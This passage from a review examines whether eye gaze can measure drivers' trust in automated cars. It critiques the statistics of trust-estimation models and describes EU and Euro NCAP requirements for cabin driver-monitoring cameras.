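Nkusi and colleagues link this to the car's camera, which warned drivers who looked away for more than 5 seconds at a stretch, or for 10 seconds out of any 30. Such warnings make gaze a worse measure of trust, because where drivers look partly reflects the warnings. That explanation is plausible but may not fully account for the result. Drivers looked away only a fifth of the time, though they could have done so for almost a third without setting off the second warning. Repeating the experiment with the warnings switched off would test the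 explanation, but it would mean letting people neglect a car that needs supervision.

In the group without handovers, individual looks away seemed to get longer over the drives, although the researchers did not test this statistically. The group with handovers looked more at the instrument cluster, where the car announced handovers, and the difference was large (partial η² = 0.240).

The claim that handovers lowered trust is weaker because the group that would experience them already reported less trust before its first drive, by 0.74 standard deviations. The two groups also took part in separate studies, months apart. Whatever its cause, the difference in trust did not show in the share of time the groups spent looking at the road.

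That share also did not reflect a difference in how the two groups responded at the end of the last drive, when the car did not react to a 10 km/h sign or the construction barrier beyond it and gave no warning. In the group that had never had a handover, 19 of 22 drivers passed the sign before they did anything, and eight hit the barrier or came within 1.5 seconds of hitting it. In the other group, the figures were 15 of 23 and four. A monitor that only added up the time drivers spent looking at the road would have rated the two groups equally ready.

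In other experiments, gaze changed in the expected direction, but too little to be convincing. In 2015 Christian Gold and colleagues had 72 people aged 19 to 79 ride in a simulated Level 3 car that issued three takeover requests. Trust was higher after the drive than before. Horizontal scanning changed as the researchers had expected, but they could not confirm it as a measure of trust. With 72 people, a correlation of 0.23 would have been significant at the 5 per cent level, so a small sample is a less likely explanation here than in most studies. Horizontal scanning may be the wrong measure because, like gaze dispersion, it does not capture what the driver is looking at.

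Christoph Strauch and colleagues studied passengers in 2019, in a field experiment and a simulator. Trust was less strongly correlated with looks at safety-relevant parts of the scene than in recent studies of drivers. In the simulator, the car's driving style affected how much passengers trusted it but not where they looked. These results would make sense if people watch the road partly so that they can act, since a passenger who distrusts the car can't respond to a hazard and so has less reason than a driver to keep checking.

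Evidence from longer use on real roads is scarce. Nkusi and colleagues cite four-week field trials on motorways in which drivers became more likely each week to be distracted while a Level 2 system was on. They also cite a field test of a simpler driver-assistance system in which trust levelled off by the fifth of ten drives. The comparison is loose because the systems were different. But if trust settles within a few drives while distraction keeps growing for weeks, habit probably explains much of the later growth. A car that treated every extra glance at a phone as a sign of more trust would then overestimate how much its most experienced drivers trust it.

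Gaze can also change without a change in trust. In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal*, older people rode in what they believed was a fully automated vehicle, which stopped once for a hazard and once as part of the planned journey. During the unexpected stop they looked longer and more often at the scene ahead, and their skin conductance stayed raised afterwards. During the planned stop they looked at the vehicle's display. Their trust was higher than before the journeys and remained high after both kinds of stop.

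This is a problem for the combination of measures that Walker and colleagues recommend. In their experiment, more gaze at the road and higher skin conductance indicated distrust, but here a hazard produced both in people who continued to trust the vehicle and may have trusted it more because it stopped.

### Displays that complicate the count

Some other results appear to contradict Hergeth and colleagues. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025), 34 people used a simulated Level 3 car in several driving modes. Higher trust went with more and longer fixations on the displays inside the car, and with a quicker first look at them, especially at the tablet. The link was strongest while the car was driving itself and during handovers. Experimenters usually put the driver's other task on a tablet. If this tablet served that purpose, the result fits the usual finding that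 drivers who trust the automation more watch the road less.

Nkusi and colleagues found the reverse for the instrument cluster, another in-vehicle display, which the less trusting group looked at more. The cluster indicated when the car was about to give up control, so looking at it was a way to check on the automation. Looks at in-vehicle displays can therefore reflect either reliance on the automation or checking on it, and a study that puts both kinds of display in one area of interest may find a positive association with trust, a negative one or none.

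*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of ways to measure trust, recommends eye tracking for tasks in which the automation, or what it is working on, has a distinct place in the scene. It cautions that glances at that place are informative about trust only at moments when trust matters.

Some experiments meet this condition better than others. In Manchon and colleagues' study, a strip along the left edge of a 10-inch tablet showed the state of the automation, and the rest of the screen held the games. The researchers counted the strip as driving environment and the games as distraction, and had to judge which one a driver was looking at from video of the face and eyes. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, the tablet sat on the steering wheel, just below the road. Confusing glances at nearby areas makes monitoring and not monitoring harder to distinguish, which usually makes a real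 link between trust and monitoring look weaker.

Pupil size is even harder to interpret. *From Black Box to Transparency*, an experiment on visual displays for automated cars, found that people who rated the system as more useful had smaller pupils, while people who rated it as easier to use had larger ones. Both ratings are supposed to rise with trust. Display brightness also affects pupil size, so a result like this could have little to do with people's opinions of the car.

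### Why only about half the studies find a link

A 2025 review by Lee and Gutzwiller covered 22 articles. About half reported that people who trusted automation more looked at it less, and the rest found no such relation. Lee and Gutzwiller wrote that gaze should be used to measure trust only when the displays people monitor are clearly separate from displays unrelated to the automation.

The experiments in cars differ so much in what they changed and what they counted that some disagreement was inevitable.

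| Study | How trust varied | Gaze measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hergeth and colleagues | Drivers' own ratings | Number of looks at the automation | Fewer with more trust |
| Walker and colleagues | Drivers' own ratings | Monitoring of the road | Less with more trust |
| Manchon and colleagues | Own ratings, extremes only | Share of time on the driving environment | 28% with more trust, 43% with less |
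| Manchon and colleagues | Own ratings, extremes only | Number of glances | No reliable difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | Own ratings, split at the average | Time on the road ahead | No reliable difference |
| Körber and colleagues | Introduction to the system | Length of looks at the other task | Longer with more trust |
| Ebinger and colleagues | Risk during the drive | Share of gaze on the other task | 42% with more trust, 27% with less |
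| Nkusi and colleagues | Announced handovers | Share of time off the road | About 20% in both groups |
| Gold and colleagues | Before and after a drive | Horizontal scanning | Expected direction, not confirmed |

Chance alone could produce an even split between significant and non-significant results. If the true correlation between trust and looking were −0.33 and every team tested 35 people, half the teams would get a significant result. If it were −0.25, the figure that Manchon and colleagues' data suggest for ordinary drivers, only about three in ten would. A team would need about 125 drivers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation that small, and none of the driving experiments in the table whose sample sizes are given above had close to that many.

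If trust and looking were unrelated, a test at the 5 per cent level would produce a significant negative correlation about one time in 40, so one would expect one such result or none among 22 articles. Lee and Gutzwiller counted about 11. The true rate of significant results is probably lower than half, because researchers who find nothing are less likely to publish, and teams that try several gaze measures have more chances of a false positive. But it would take an implausible number of unpublished failures to explain 11 such results by chance.

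Rough measures of trust weaken the correlation further. Unreliable measurement shrinks it according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of gaze measure)

where reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. Suppose that a single trust question has a reliability of 0.6 and a few minutes of gaze data 0.7. A true correlation of −0.4 then shows up as about −0.26. Many of these experiments rely on single questions because drivers can answer them without stopping. Manchon and colleagues used both kinds of measure, and their nine-question scale picked up a difference in how the two groups' trust grew that their single question missed. Asking the same question eight times in a drive and averaging the answers, as Ebinger and colleagues did, gets some of the precision back.

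Finally, studies differ in whether they compare drivers with each other or follow each driver over time. Suppose that Anna rates her trust in the car at 5 and looks at the road ten times a minute because she is restless, while Ben rates his at 3 and looks five times. An hour later, Anna rates her trust at 6 and looks eight times a minute, and Ben rates his at 4 and looks three times. Each of them looks less as trust grows, as Hergeth and colleagues would predict, but at both times Anna, who trusts the car more, looks at the road more than Ben.

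Real drivers are likely to differ in restlessness, boredom and taste in videos by a large amount compared with the effect of trust, so the correlation between trust and looking can be weak or even positive across people when it is strong and negative within each person. Most of the correlations above compare people. Some experiments that followed the same people over time found that trust and looking changed together, as Hergeth and colleagues did over a session and Ebinger and colleagues did between two drives. Others found this less clearly, and Nkusi and colleagues' five drives are the main counterexample. To separate the effect of trust from habit, an experiment would have to change only what drivers believe about the car, more than once and in both directions, so that trust falls at some point while familiarity keeps growing. If drivers then looked at the road more again, habit could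 not be the reason.

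## Estimating trust in real time from gaze

Group averages can show that trust affects gaze, but a car has to estimate how much its own driver trusts it at that moment. In 2019 Yidu Lu and Nadine Sarter looked for eye measures that could reveal trust without interrupting anyone. Their participants searched video from six simulated drones for particular targets, with help from software that was right either 95 or 50 per cent of the time. Lu and Sarter told some of them how reliable it was.

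People looked more often, and for longer, where the software was unreliable. The reliability information also changed how they searched, including the average length of their saccades. This may be because people check what they distrust, but a simpler explanation is that software that is wrong half the time leaves them more work, regardless of trust. Designers also often know roughly how reliable a system is without eye tracking. Gaze would be more useful if it could distinguish between people who trust the same software to different degrees, which comparing reliability levels can't test.

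Lu and Sarter went on to build models that infer trust from live eye data. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports that this 2020 work covered five kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, and compared models of individuals with models of a group. An individual model can allow for a person's habits, but it needs trust ratings from that person first. A group model can be used on a new person immediately, but it may mistake a driver's restlessness for distrust.

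### A running estimate of trust

In 2021 Azevedo-Sa and colleagues published a trust estimator based on what the car has done and how the driver has behaved since. Their 80 participants sat in a simulated Level 3 car that could not steer around abandoned vehicles, so it warned them to take over. Between warnings they searched a touchscreen for the letter Q among Os. They earned a point for each Q, lost five if they ignored a warning and it ended in emergency braking, and received a cash bonus for high scores.

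Each person did two drives of 12 events. In one group, every event was a correct warning. In the other three, four of the 12 events were false alarms, missed obstacles or two of each, depending on the group.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues treated trust as a hidden number from 0 to 100 that changes only at these events:

trust after = a × trust before + b_L L + b_F F + b_M M + random change

L, F and M are 1 if the event is a correct warning, a false alarm or a miss respectively, and 0 otherwise. The b values give the amount by which each kind of event moves trust, and a sets how much of the earlier trust carries over. The researchers also measured the driver's behaviour from each event to the next: the share of time she looked at the search task, the share of time she had the automation on, and the points she scored per second. They assumed that each measure rises with trust:

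measure = c × trust + noise

A Kalman filter combines the two equations. It predicts the driver's trust from the event, then corrects the prediction using her behaviour. With a single measure, converted into points of trust, the correction is

gain = prediction variance / (prediction variance + reading variance)

new estimate = prediction + gain × (reading − prediction)

new variance = (1 − gain) × prediction variance

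Suppose the filter predicts a trust of 60 with a variance of 100, or a typical error of 10 points. The driver then looks at the search task so much that her gaze alone would suggest a trust of 80, with a variance of 300. The gain is 100 / (100 + 300) = 0.25. The new estimate is 60 + 0.25 × (80 − 60) = 65, and its variance is (1 − 0.25) × 100 = 75, so the typical error falls to about 8.7 points.

Now suppose the car gives a false alarm. In the model, this lowers trust by 5 points on average, and random change adds 25 to the variance. With *a* equal to 1, the prediction is 60, again with a variance of 100. If the driver looks at the search task as much as before, the estimate returns to 65. It will return to 65 after every further false alarm as long as the driver's gaze stays the same, whereas an estimate based on events alone would drop by 5 points each time.

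The filter treats the noise in the three behaviour measures as independent. This assumption is doubtful because participants were not allowed to search for letters while driving, so switching off the automation lowered all three measures at once. In the example, three independent readings, each with a variance of 300, would cut the variance of the estimate from 100 to 50. If all three were really the same reading, the variance should fall only to 75, so the filter would understate its uncertainty.

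### Four drivers the model had not seen

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues fitted the model to 76 participants and tested it on the other four, one from each group. The typical error was below 10 points out of 100 for one driver and below 20 for the other three. The estimates usually moved closer to the drivers' reported trust during the drive, although 12 events were not enough for the driver who experienced only false alarms.

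The reported trust scores were partly reconstructed. After an event, participants stopped the car and chose one of five answers, from "Decreased Significantly" to "Increased Significantly". They filled in a full trust questionnaire only at the end of each drive. The researchers worked backwards from that final score, counting each step on the five-point scale as 3 points of trust. If a driver finished at 70 and the last answer was a one-step increase, trust before that event was 67. If the previous answer was a two-step decrease, trust before the earlier event was 73.

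Azevedo-Sa and colleagues chose a step of 3 points so that the changes would be noticeable without taking trust off the scale, and found that smaller values gave similar results. If a driver's trust fell by one step after each of the four failures in a drive, it would fall 12 points in total, and an estimator with an error of up to 20 points could miss that completely. The estimator's improvement over a drive may therefore come mainly from finding each driver's general level of trust, and much less from following its rises and falls.

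Azevedo-Sa and colleagues did not report a comparison with an estimator that starts every driver at the group's average trust and adjusts it using the events alone, so their results don't show how much the behaviour measures improved the estimates.

After a false alarm at the eighth event, one test driver reported a drop in trust, but then looked at the search task more, used the automation more and scored faster, and the estimate of the driver's trust rose. Either the report or the estimate may be wrong. The driver may have felt obliged to report lower trust because an experimenter asked about it just after a false alarm. Or the driver may have trusted the car less but hurried back to the search task to make up for lost time, since the bonus depended on the score.

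### Learning trust from examples

Another approach is to collect many trust ratings, record the driver's physiological signals just before each one, and use software to find how the signals relate to the ratings. In Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues' *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022), students played Tetris on a tablet in a simulated Level 3 car and rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. Data from 59 of them were usable. Each met eight takeover situations. One group had only correct takeover requests, another had four false alarms, and in a third the car missed four of the hazards.

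Average trust was 8.0 with correct requests, 7.7 with false alarms and 5.6 with misses. Ayoub and colleagues left the false-alarm group out of their model because its trust had hardly fallen. But in Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' study, the test drivers usually reported a drop in trust after a false alarm. The questions may explain the difference, because asking people whether their trust has just changed can prompt them to report a change.

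The model had 17 inputs for each rating, taken from the 25 seconds before it. Twelve came from gaze (the number, duration and spread of fixations on each of four screens), three from the heartbeat and two from skin conductance. Ayoub and colleagues counted ratings of 5 or more as trust and the rest as distrust. Their best model, XGBoost, classified 81.6 per cent of the ratings correctly. But 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings counted as trust, so always answering "trust" would have been right 78.3 per cent of the time.

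They also trained the model on smaller samples of the "trust" ratings, keeping all 484 "distrust" ratings. The second-to-last column shows the score of a program that always answers "trust".

| "Trust" ratings | "Distrust" ratings | Model's accuracy | Always "trust" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 484 | 484 | 74.8% | 50.0% | 24.8 points |
| 968 | 484 | 78.5% | 66.7% | 11.8 points |
| 1,452 | 484 | 79.8% | 75.0% | 4.8 points |
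| 1,745 | 484 | 81.6% | 78.3% | 3.3 points |

Ayoub and colleagues observed that the model did better with more "trust" ratings, but the table suggests that this was mostly because the task got easier. The balanced sample in the first row is the best evidence that the signals contain information about trust.

The model's inputs may also contain information about who is driving. The 37 remaining drivers gave about 60 ratings each, and Ayoub and colleagues do not mention keeping each driver's ratings together when they divided the data for testing, so the model may have been tested on drivers it was trained on. The most important input was the driver's highest heart rate in the window, which could have helped the model recognise individual drivers, as pupil size could have in Zhou and colleagues' model of situation awareness. Ayoub and colleagues instead suggest that heart rate rises when people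 shut out their surroundings, which would let trusting drivers concentrate on the game.

Four of the seven inputs in the best version of the model came from gaze. More fixations on the centre screen, which showed the road ahead, lowered the predicted trust, consistent with Hergeth and colleagues' finding. The effect of fixations on the tablet was unclear. Higher skin conductance was associated with more trust, the opposite of what Walker and colleagues found. Ayoub and colleagues think this may be because the Tetris players were excited. Ayoub and colleagues did not report a version without gaze, so it is uncertain how much the eye tracker contributed.

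### High scores and how they arise

Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) report the highest accuracy in *TRUCE-AV*, a public dataset of 31 people riding in a simulated fully automated car. A camera recorded their gaze direction and facial expressions, and a wearable sensor recorded their heart rate. They rated their trust from 1 to 10 ten times during the first drive and seven times during the second. A random forest predicted the exact rating 94 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for logistic regression.

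The 94 per cent depends on how Bhalla and colleagues prepared the data. They drew straight lines between the ratings to give every moment a trust value, then cut the recordings into 10-second windows starting a tenth of a second apart. This turned about 530 ratings into more than 400,000 examples, with neighbouring examples sharing 99 per cent of their data. They tested the models by five-fold cross-validation and don't mention keeping each person's data, or each drive's, within a single fold. If they divided the windows at random, almost every test window had a near-copy in the training data with the same trust value. A random forest can exploit near-copies, but logistic regression can't because it has to fit one simple rule to all the data.

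Bhalla and colleagues' results for comfort point the same way. Participants reported discomfort continuously by squeezing a lever, so no ratings had to be interpolated. Using the same signals, the best model explained only 17 per cent of the variation in comfort, even though people's comfort and trust ratings were closely related. Interpolated trust changes slowly, so a model can do nearly as well by identifying the moment a sample comes from as by estimating trust. Facial expression mattered most to the trust model, gaze had a moderate effect and heart rate contributed least, although heart rate ranked highest in Ayoub and colleagues' study.

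Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, used gaze but not heart rate or skin conductance. Twenty-two participants directed simulated drones to search for tornado survivors while software recommended flight paths. The software alternated between good and poor advice every three minutes, and participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 every 30 to 60 seconds. The researchers split each person's ratings into high and low at that person's median, and turned the gaze from the 30 seconds before each rating into a heat map.

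Gaze was more scattered when trust was low. Gibbs and colleagues trained a classifier on the heat maps, but it did not work well for people whose data it had not seen. They then built a separate model for each person, and the best kind was right 76 per cent of the time. It found every case of low trust, and 76 per cent of the cases it labelled "low" were correct. A program that labelled every case "low" would get the same results. Models that used both labels were right slightly less often. The average difference in scatter may still be real, but it was too small or too variable to identify a person's trust at a given moment.

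### Detecting overtrust and undertrust

To detect overtrust, an estimator has to compare a person's trust with the system's reliability. Wang, Hou and colleagues attempted this with ten people who watched aircraft and other targets move around a map. Software raised an alert when a target approached a protected area, and participants accepted or rejected the alert. They did 30 of these tasks at each of four reliability levels, from 50 to 90 per cent. The researchers told them the level in advance and had them fill in a trust questionnaire after every six tasks.

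To obtain a trust value for every task, Wang and colleagues filled the gaps using a model of the participant's experience with the alerts:

trust = α / (α + β)

A correct result from the software adds a fixed amount to α, and a wrong one adds a different amount to β. Suppose α is 6 and β is 4, so trust is 6/10, or 0.60. A success that adds 1 to α would raise trust to 7/11, or 0.64, while a failure that adds 2 to β would lower it to 6/12, or 0.50. Later events change trust less because α and β keep growing, which matches how trust tends to settle with experience.

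The researchers then put trust and reliability on the same scale from 0 to 100. They labelled trust more than 5 per cent below reliability as undertrust, and trust more than 5 per cent above it as overtrust. For software that is right 80 per cent of the time, calibrated trust would be between 76 and 84. But a questionnaire score of 80 doesn't mean that the person thinks the software is right 80 per cent of the time. One of the twelve questions asks whether the system is genuinely interested in the user's needs, and an operator could reasonably answer no while judging the software's reliability perfectly.

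A random forest that classified trust from eye data identified 88 per cent of the undertrust cases but only 51 per cent of the overtrust cases. Overtrust is the more dangerous mistake for someone supervising a car. The most useful measures were the time spent on saccades and the ratio of that time to the time spent on fixations. Wang and colleagues interpret a lot of scanning as a sign that the person is checking the system.

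Calibration is hard to infer from gaze alone because it depends on the software's reliability as well as the person's trust. A person whose trust is 70 out of 100 overtrusts software that is right half the time and undertrusts software that is right 90% of the time. If gaze reflected only trust, a classifier could not tell these cases apart. This classifier could do so only by picking up something else, such as how often the alerts were wrong or how tired people were by a particular block of tasks.

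For cases in the calibrated range, Wang and colleagues trained a second random forest to estimate the exact trust score. It explained 90 per cent of the variation, with a typical error of 1.4, presumably in points out of 100. But the model's inputs also included the software's reliability, and calibrated trust is by definition within 5 per cent of reliability. At 80 per cent reliability, someone with no eye data who guessed 80 every time would typically be wrong by about 2.3 points.

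The trust values also came largely from the event model. Only one task in six had a questionnaire score, and Wang and colleagues trained the eye model to reproduce values that the event model had already calculated from the alerts and people's responses to them. A real system with access to those alerts and responses could calculate the same values without an eye tracker.

### An estimator that does without gaze

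Jeevanandam and Jain estimate trust, perceived risk and workload without gaze data. Their estimator updates its range of possible values every second. The range widens over time, because the driver's state may have changed, and narrows when the driver does something that rules out some of those values.

For example, one participant tended to use the automation when trust was above 0.65 and perceived risk below 0.3, on scales from 0 to 1. If the model puts this driver's trust between 0.55 and 0.80 and the driver leaves the automation on, the range narrows to between 0.65 and 0.80. The real calculation uses looser boundaries because the thresholds are uncertain. A rating given at a junction narrows the range further. If a rating falls outside the range, the model was wrong, and the software refits it to all the data so far.

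Jeevanandam and Jain had 20 participants but could not use the estimator for five of them. Two crashed, and the other three never switched the automation on or off during the first part of the drive, so there was no data for learning what made them do it. For the other 15, the estimator learned from the first part of the drive and made estimates for the rest.

The estimated ranges agreed with every later rating for four participants. For one of them, the range covered on average only 0.4 per cent of the possible values, which is impressive. For two more of the four, it covered more than a third, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy. Other participants' scores of 50, 67, 75 and 80 per cent suggest that each gave only about three to five ratings in the test period.

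More usefully, the estimates helped to predict whether a driver would be using the automation up to a minute later. For predictions 60 seconds ahead, the average area under the curve was 0.82, compared with 0.68 for the same model without updates during the test, where 0.5 is guessing. Ratings and the driver's use of the automation therefore carry a good deal of information on their own. Most of the earlier trust estimators that Jeevanandam and Jain list also rely on such records and not on eye tracking.

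### Comparing the tests

The estimators differ in what they count as the driver's true trust and in which data they hold back for testing.

| Estimator | People | What counts as true trust | Test data | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azevedo-Sa and colleagues | 80 | Final questionnaire, worked backwards through change ratings | Four new drivers | At each event |
| Ayoub and colleagues | 37 | Rating every 25 seconds | A tenth of the ratings at a time, no separation of drivers mentioned | Every 25 seconds |
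| Bhalla and colleagues | 31 | 17 ratings joined by straight lines | A fifth of the windows at a time, no separation of people mentioned | Every 0.1 seconds |
| Gibbs and colleagues | 22 | Rating every 30 to 60 seconds | A fifth of the same person's data | At each rating |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | Questionnaire every six tasks, gaps filled from events | A fifth of the data, no separation of people mentioned | At each task |
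| Jeevanandam and Jain | 15 | Ratings at junctions | Later part of the same drive | Every second |

Two teams tested a model on people whose data had not been used to train it. Gibbs and colleagues report that theirs did poorly but give no figures, and Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' four drivers are too few to show how often such a model would fail. Training and testing a model on the same person is reasonable if the finished product will also learn from that person. Jeevanandam and Jain's way of dividing the data is the most realistic version of this test, because the model learns from the past and estimates the future. A random division lets a model learn from ratings that the driver gave after the moment being estimated, which a car could never do.

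Most of the studies also don't compare their models with a simple baseline. Trust usually changes little in 25 seconds, so the driver's last rating would probably be a good estimate of current trust. An eye-based model should beat that estimate, or at least perform well when no recent rating exists.

Frequent estimates of trust are of little use if there are few ratings to check them against. Bhalla and colleagues' windows move forward ten times a second, but people rated their trust only about once every 80 seconds, so the data can't show whether the model follows a change that comes and goes within half a minute. *Data-driven Approaches to Enhance the Human Experience in Human-Robot Systems*, a University of California dissertation, describes an alternative in which people reported their trust continuously with a joystick. A joystick captures fast changes, but moving it takes some attention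 and keeps people thinking about their trust.

### What gaze could add to the record of events

None of these studies compared an estimate from events alone with one from the same events plus gaze, but gaze should help to distinguish drivers who have had the same alarms. An event model gives them all the same estimate unless it also has their ratings or other behaviour, whereas their gaze differs from the first minute. Events are also rare on a quiet motorway, and the car may not detect all of them. If it misses a cyclist and never detects the error, the failure is absent from its record. A driver who noticed the cyclist may watch the road more closely afterwards, and her gaze would be the only sign that her trust had fallen. Gaze would also be the only sign of a change in trust if a driver left the automation on for a whole drive, because her use of it would never change.

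Habit limits the benefit. Return to the illustration in which the prediction has a variance of 100 and a gaze reading has a variance of 300. If all the noise in the reading were momentary, ten readings would cut the variance to 23, provided the driver's trust stayed constant. Suppose instead that half of the noise, a variance of 150, comes from a lasting habit, such as a fondness for looking out of the window. More readings do not average that out. However long the car watches, the variance cannot fall below

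1 / (1/100 + 1/150) = 60

so the typical error falls from 10 points to 7.7 at best. To do better, the car would have to learn the driver's habits, for instance by asking her for a few ratings early on and comparing them with her gaze.

The meaning of a gaze measure may also depend on why a person distrusts the automation. In Li, Hu and colleagues' *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (2026), 13 people supervised a simulated car that drove normally, aggressively or hesitantly. Aggressive driving lowered trust, and the share of saccades that were large fell from 10 per cent in normal driving to 7 per cent. Hesitant driving did not reliably lower trust, but the number of fixations longer than 400 milliseconds rose from 115 to 201.

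Li and colleagues suggest that different kinds of distrust come with different patterns of gaze. The evidence is thin, partly because a car that stops for long periods probably takes longer over the same route, which leaves more time for long fixations. But an estimator that converts gaze into trust with one fixed coefficient, as the Kalman filter does, would be wrong whether they are right or the longer drive merely gave people more time to stare.

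Researchers could measure how much gaze contributes to trust estimates without running a new experiment. They could run Azevedo-Sa and colleagues' filter twice on the same drivers' data, once as published and once without the gaze measure, and compare the errors. Bhalla and colleagues' dataset allows a similar test because it also records the traffic and the car's speed. Researchers could train one model on the driving events and another on the events plus gaze, using 30 of the 31 people each time, and compare the errors on the person left out.

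## Eye tracking in real vehicles: advantages, limits and rules

Most of the experiments described so far took place in simulators, with eye trackers that few drivers will ever own, but ordinary cars now have cabin cameras. According to Evertiq's *Nya EU-krav gör förarövervakning obligatorisk i alla nya fordon* (2026), every new car, lorry and bus sold in the EU since 7 July 2026 must be able to detect when its driver is visually distracted. Shu (2026), in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, describes cabin cameras and sensors as critical for meeting this rule. A carmaker that wanted to estimate trust from gaze might therefore need only new software. But the gaze measures would have to work with a cheap camera, in changing light, and in a car that warns drivers when they look away.

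### Cameras and the alternatives

A camera behind the steering wheel can track the driver's eyes for the whole journey without touching her or requiring her to do anything. Measuring skin conductance, by contrast, means she has to wear electrodes or a wristband. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, usually needs electrodes on the scalp, and few people would wear an EEG cap to drive to work.

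| Measure | What the driver has to do | Delay | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Stop and answer | Minutes, or until the drive ends | Wording, wish to please |
| Skin conductance | Wear electrodes or a wristband | A few seconds | Heat, excitement, alarm |
| Heart rate | Wear a strap or watch | Seconds, but longer for its variability | Exertion, caffeine, excitement |
| EEG | Wear electrodes | Under a second | Blinks, muscle movement |
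| Eye camera | Nothing | Under a second for one look | Traffic, other tasks, warnings |

The short delay in the last row is less useful for measuring trust than for detecting distraction. A camera can register a single look almost at once, but it takes several minutes to measure how often a driver looks up.

None of the sensors is specific to trust, which drivers report directly only in the questionnaire. Unlike heart rate and skin conductance, however, gaze has a direction, so it can help show what alarmed the driver. A look at the left mirror, for example, narrows down the cause. This is most useful just before a takeover, when it matters which mirrors the driver has checked.

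In *Integrating trust in automation into driver state monitoring systems*, Perello-March, Burns and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for adding drivers' trust in automation to what cars' existing systems monitor. They noted that production cars already monitored drowsiness, fatigue and distraction, but that nobody had yet used such systems to monitor trust.

### What a production camera can measure

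Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) sets out the conditions a cabin camera must handle. Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars in Europe, and carmakers want its points. To earn them for driver monitoring, a system must work in light from 1 lux (night) to 100,000 lux (bright daylight), for people of every skin type, and for eyes that open from 6 to 12 millimetres. It must also work when the driver is talking, bearded or wearing a face mask.

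The protocol allows other obstacles to stop the system working, as long as the system alerts the driver within ten seconds. These include caps, a fringe over the eyes, thick eyelash make-up, a hand at the top of the steering wheel and sunglasses that let through less than 15 per cent of the light. The system must still work with lenses that let through more than 70 per cent, and the protocol sets no requirement for lenses in between. The percentages refer to the light that the camera uses, usually infrared, so a driver can't tell from the look of her sunglasses whether the camera can film her eyes through them.

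These required ranges don't show how often a system errs within them. Carmakers supply most of the evidence, and laboratories then make spot checks. According to Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the test driver wears one randomly chosen accessory, such as a cap or dark sunglasses, but the laboratory must avoid strong shadows and driving toward or away from direct sun. The track tests therefore leave out the low evening sun, which is probably among the hardest conditions for a camera that relies on infrared light. Euro NCAP also drives each car on public roads, where the driver notes any false warnings.

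The EU's test is easier. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require at least one test driver. Unless the carmaker chooses otherwise, the driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard. The driver stares at up to 14 places in the cabin, such as the lap and the gear shifter, at two speeds. If no warning comes, the driver repeats the look up to twice, and the system fails only if it misses all three.

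A system that randomly missed one long look in five would miss three in a row with a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008. With 28 combinations of place and speed, it would pass the whole test about 80 per cent of the time (0.992²⁸). Real misses are probably less random. A camera that always mistook a look at the air vents for a look at the windscreen would fail. The check therefore catches consistent errors much better than occasional ones. It also counts only missed distractions, although the rule also calls for carmakers to minimise false warnings in real driving.

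Head movement is another source of error. Euro NCAP distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns toward the target, from "lizard" movements, in which mostly the eyes move. If sunglasses hide the eyes, the system can still follow the head, but it will miss lizard movements.

The EU rule requires only a coarse estimate of gaze. It covers looks at roughly everything below a plane that slopes 30° down from the driver's eyes, except the windscreen, the windows and a 10° border around them. A camera with a gaze error of about 4° can usually place a look on the correct side of this boundary, which is enough to measure the monitoring ratio and the length of a look away.

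Pupil size is much harder to measure. As an illustration, a camera 70 centimetres from the driver's face, with 1,600 pixels across a 60° view, captures a width of about 81 centimetres at that distance. Each pixel therefore covers about half a millimetre, which is about the largest change in pupil diameter that mental effort causes. Software can estimate the edge of the pupil to a fraction of a pixel, and a better camera would help, but neither would remove the effect of daylight.

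The frame rate rules out some other measures. At 30 images a second, a camera can miss a saccade. Wang and colleagues' estimator of overtrust relied mainly on the time people spent on saccades, so it would lose its best inputs. Blinks last long enough to appear in several images, but an error of one image changes the measured length of a blink by 33 milliseconds. That is a fifth of a short blink, and could hide the shortening that workload causes.

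Long eye closures are easier to detect, but the software needs to know what the driver's open eye looks like. A half-closed eye that opens to 12 millimetres has the same gap between the lids as a fully open eye that opens to 6 millimetres. Euro NCAP gives systems up to ten minutes at the start of each journey to learn before they have to detect drowsiness and other impairment. For measuring trust, a production camera can probably supply little more than how often, how long and for what share of the time a driver looks at the road.

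### Ten minutes on a real motorway

Omozik, Yang and colleagues, in *How Long Does It Take to Relax?*, tested whether these simple measures change as drivers get used to automation in real traffic. Participants rode along a motorway near Munich in a car that appeared to drive itself at up to 130 km/h but was driven by a person in the back, hidden by a two-way mirror. The researchers told participants that they did not have to monitor the system and could do something else. Of 41 participants, 27 gave usable data, because roadworks and accidents disrupted the other drives.

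During about the first two minutes of automated driving, the median driver's longest look off the road was 0 seconds. After 11 minutes it was 4 seconds, with a range of 1 to 52 seconds across drivers. The share of people sitting in a loose posture rose from 44 to 93 per cent over the main drive. This agrees with the simulator studies in which people looked away more as they got used to the car.

It is unclear whether the looks measured trust. Omozik and colleagues found no significant correlation between when people relaxed, judged from video, and when they said they had, but the samples were too small to show that the two were unrelated. The time of a driver's longest look away correlated significantly (0.34) with when the driver started another task. Its correlation with when drivers spontaneously remarked that they felt relaxed or used to the car was slightly higher (0.36) but not significant,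 presumably because only 17 people made such a remark.

The researchers also suggest that people who kept looking at the road may have been interested in how the car drove rather than distrustful of it. Looking away levelled off after 13 minutes, perhaps because people had grown bored with their phones and newspapers. A production camera would correctly record where both groups looked, but could still give the wrong impression of their trust.

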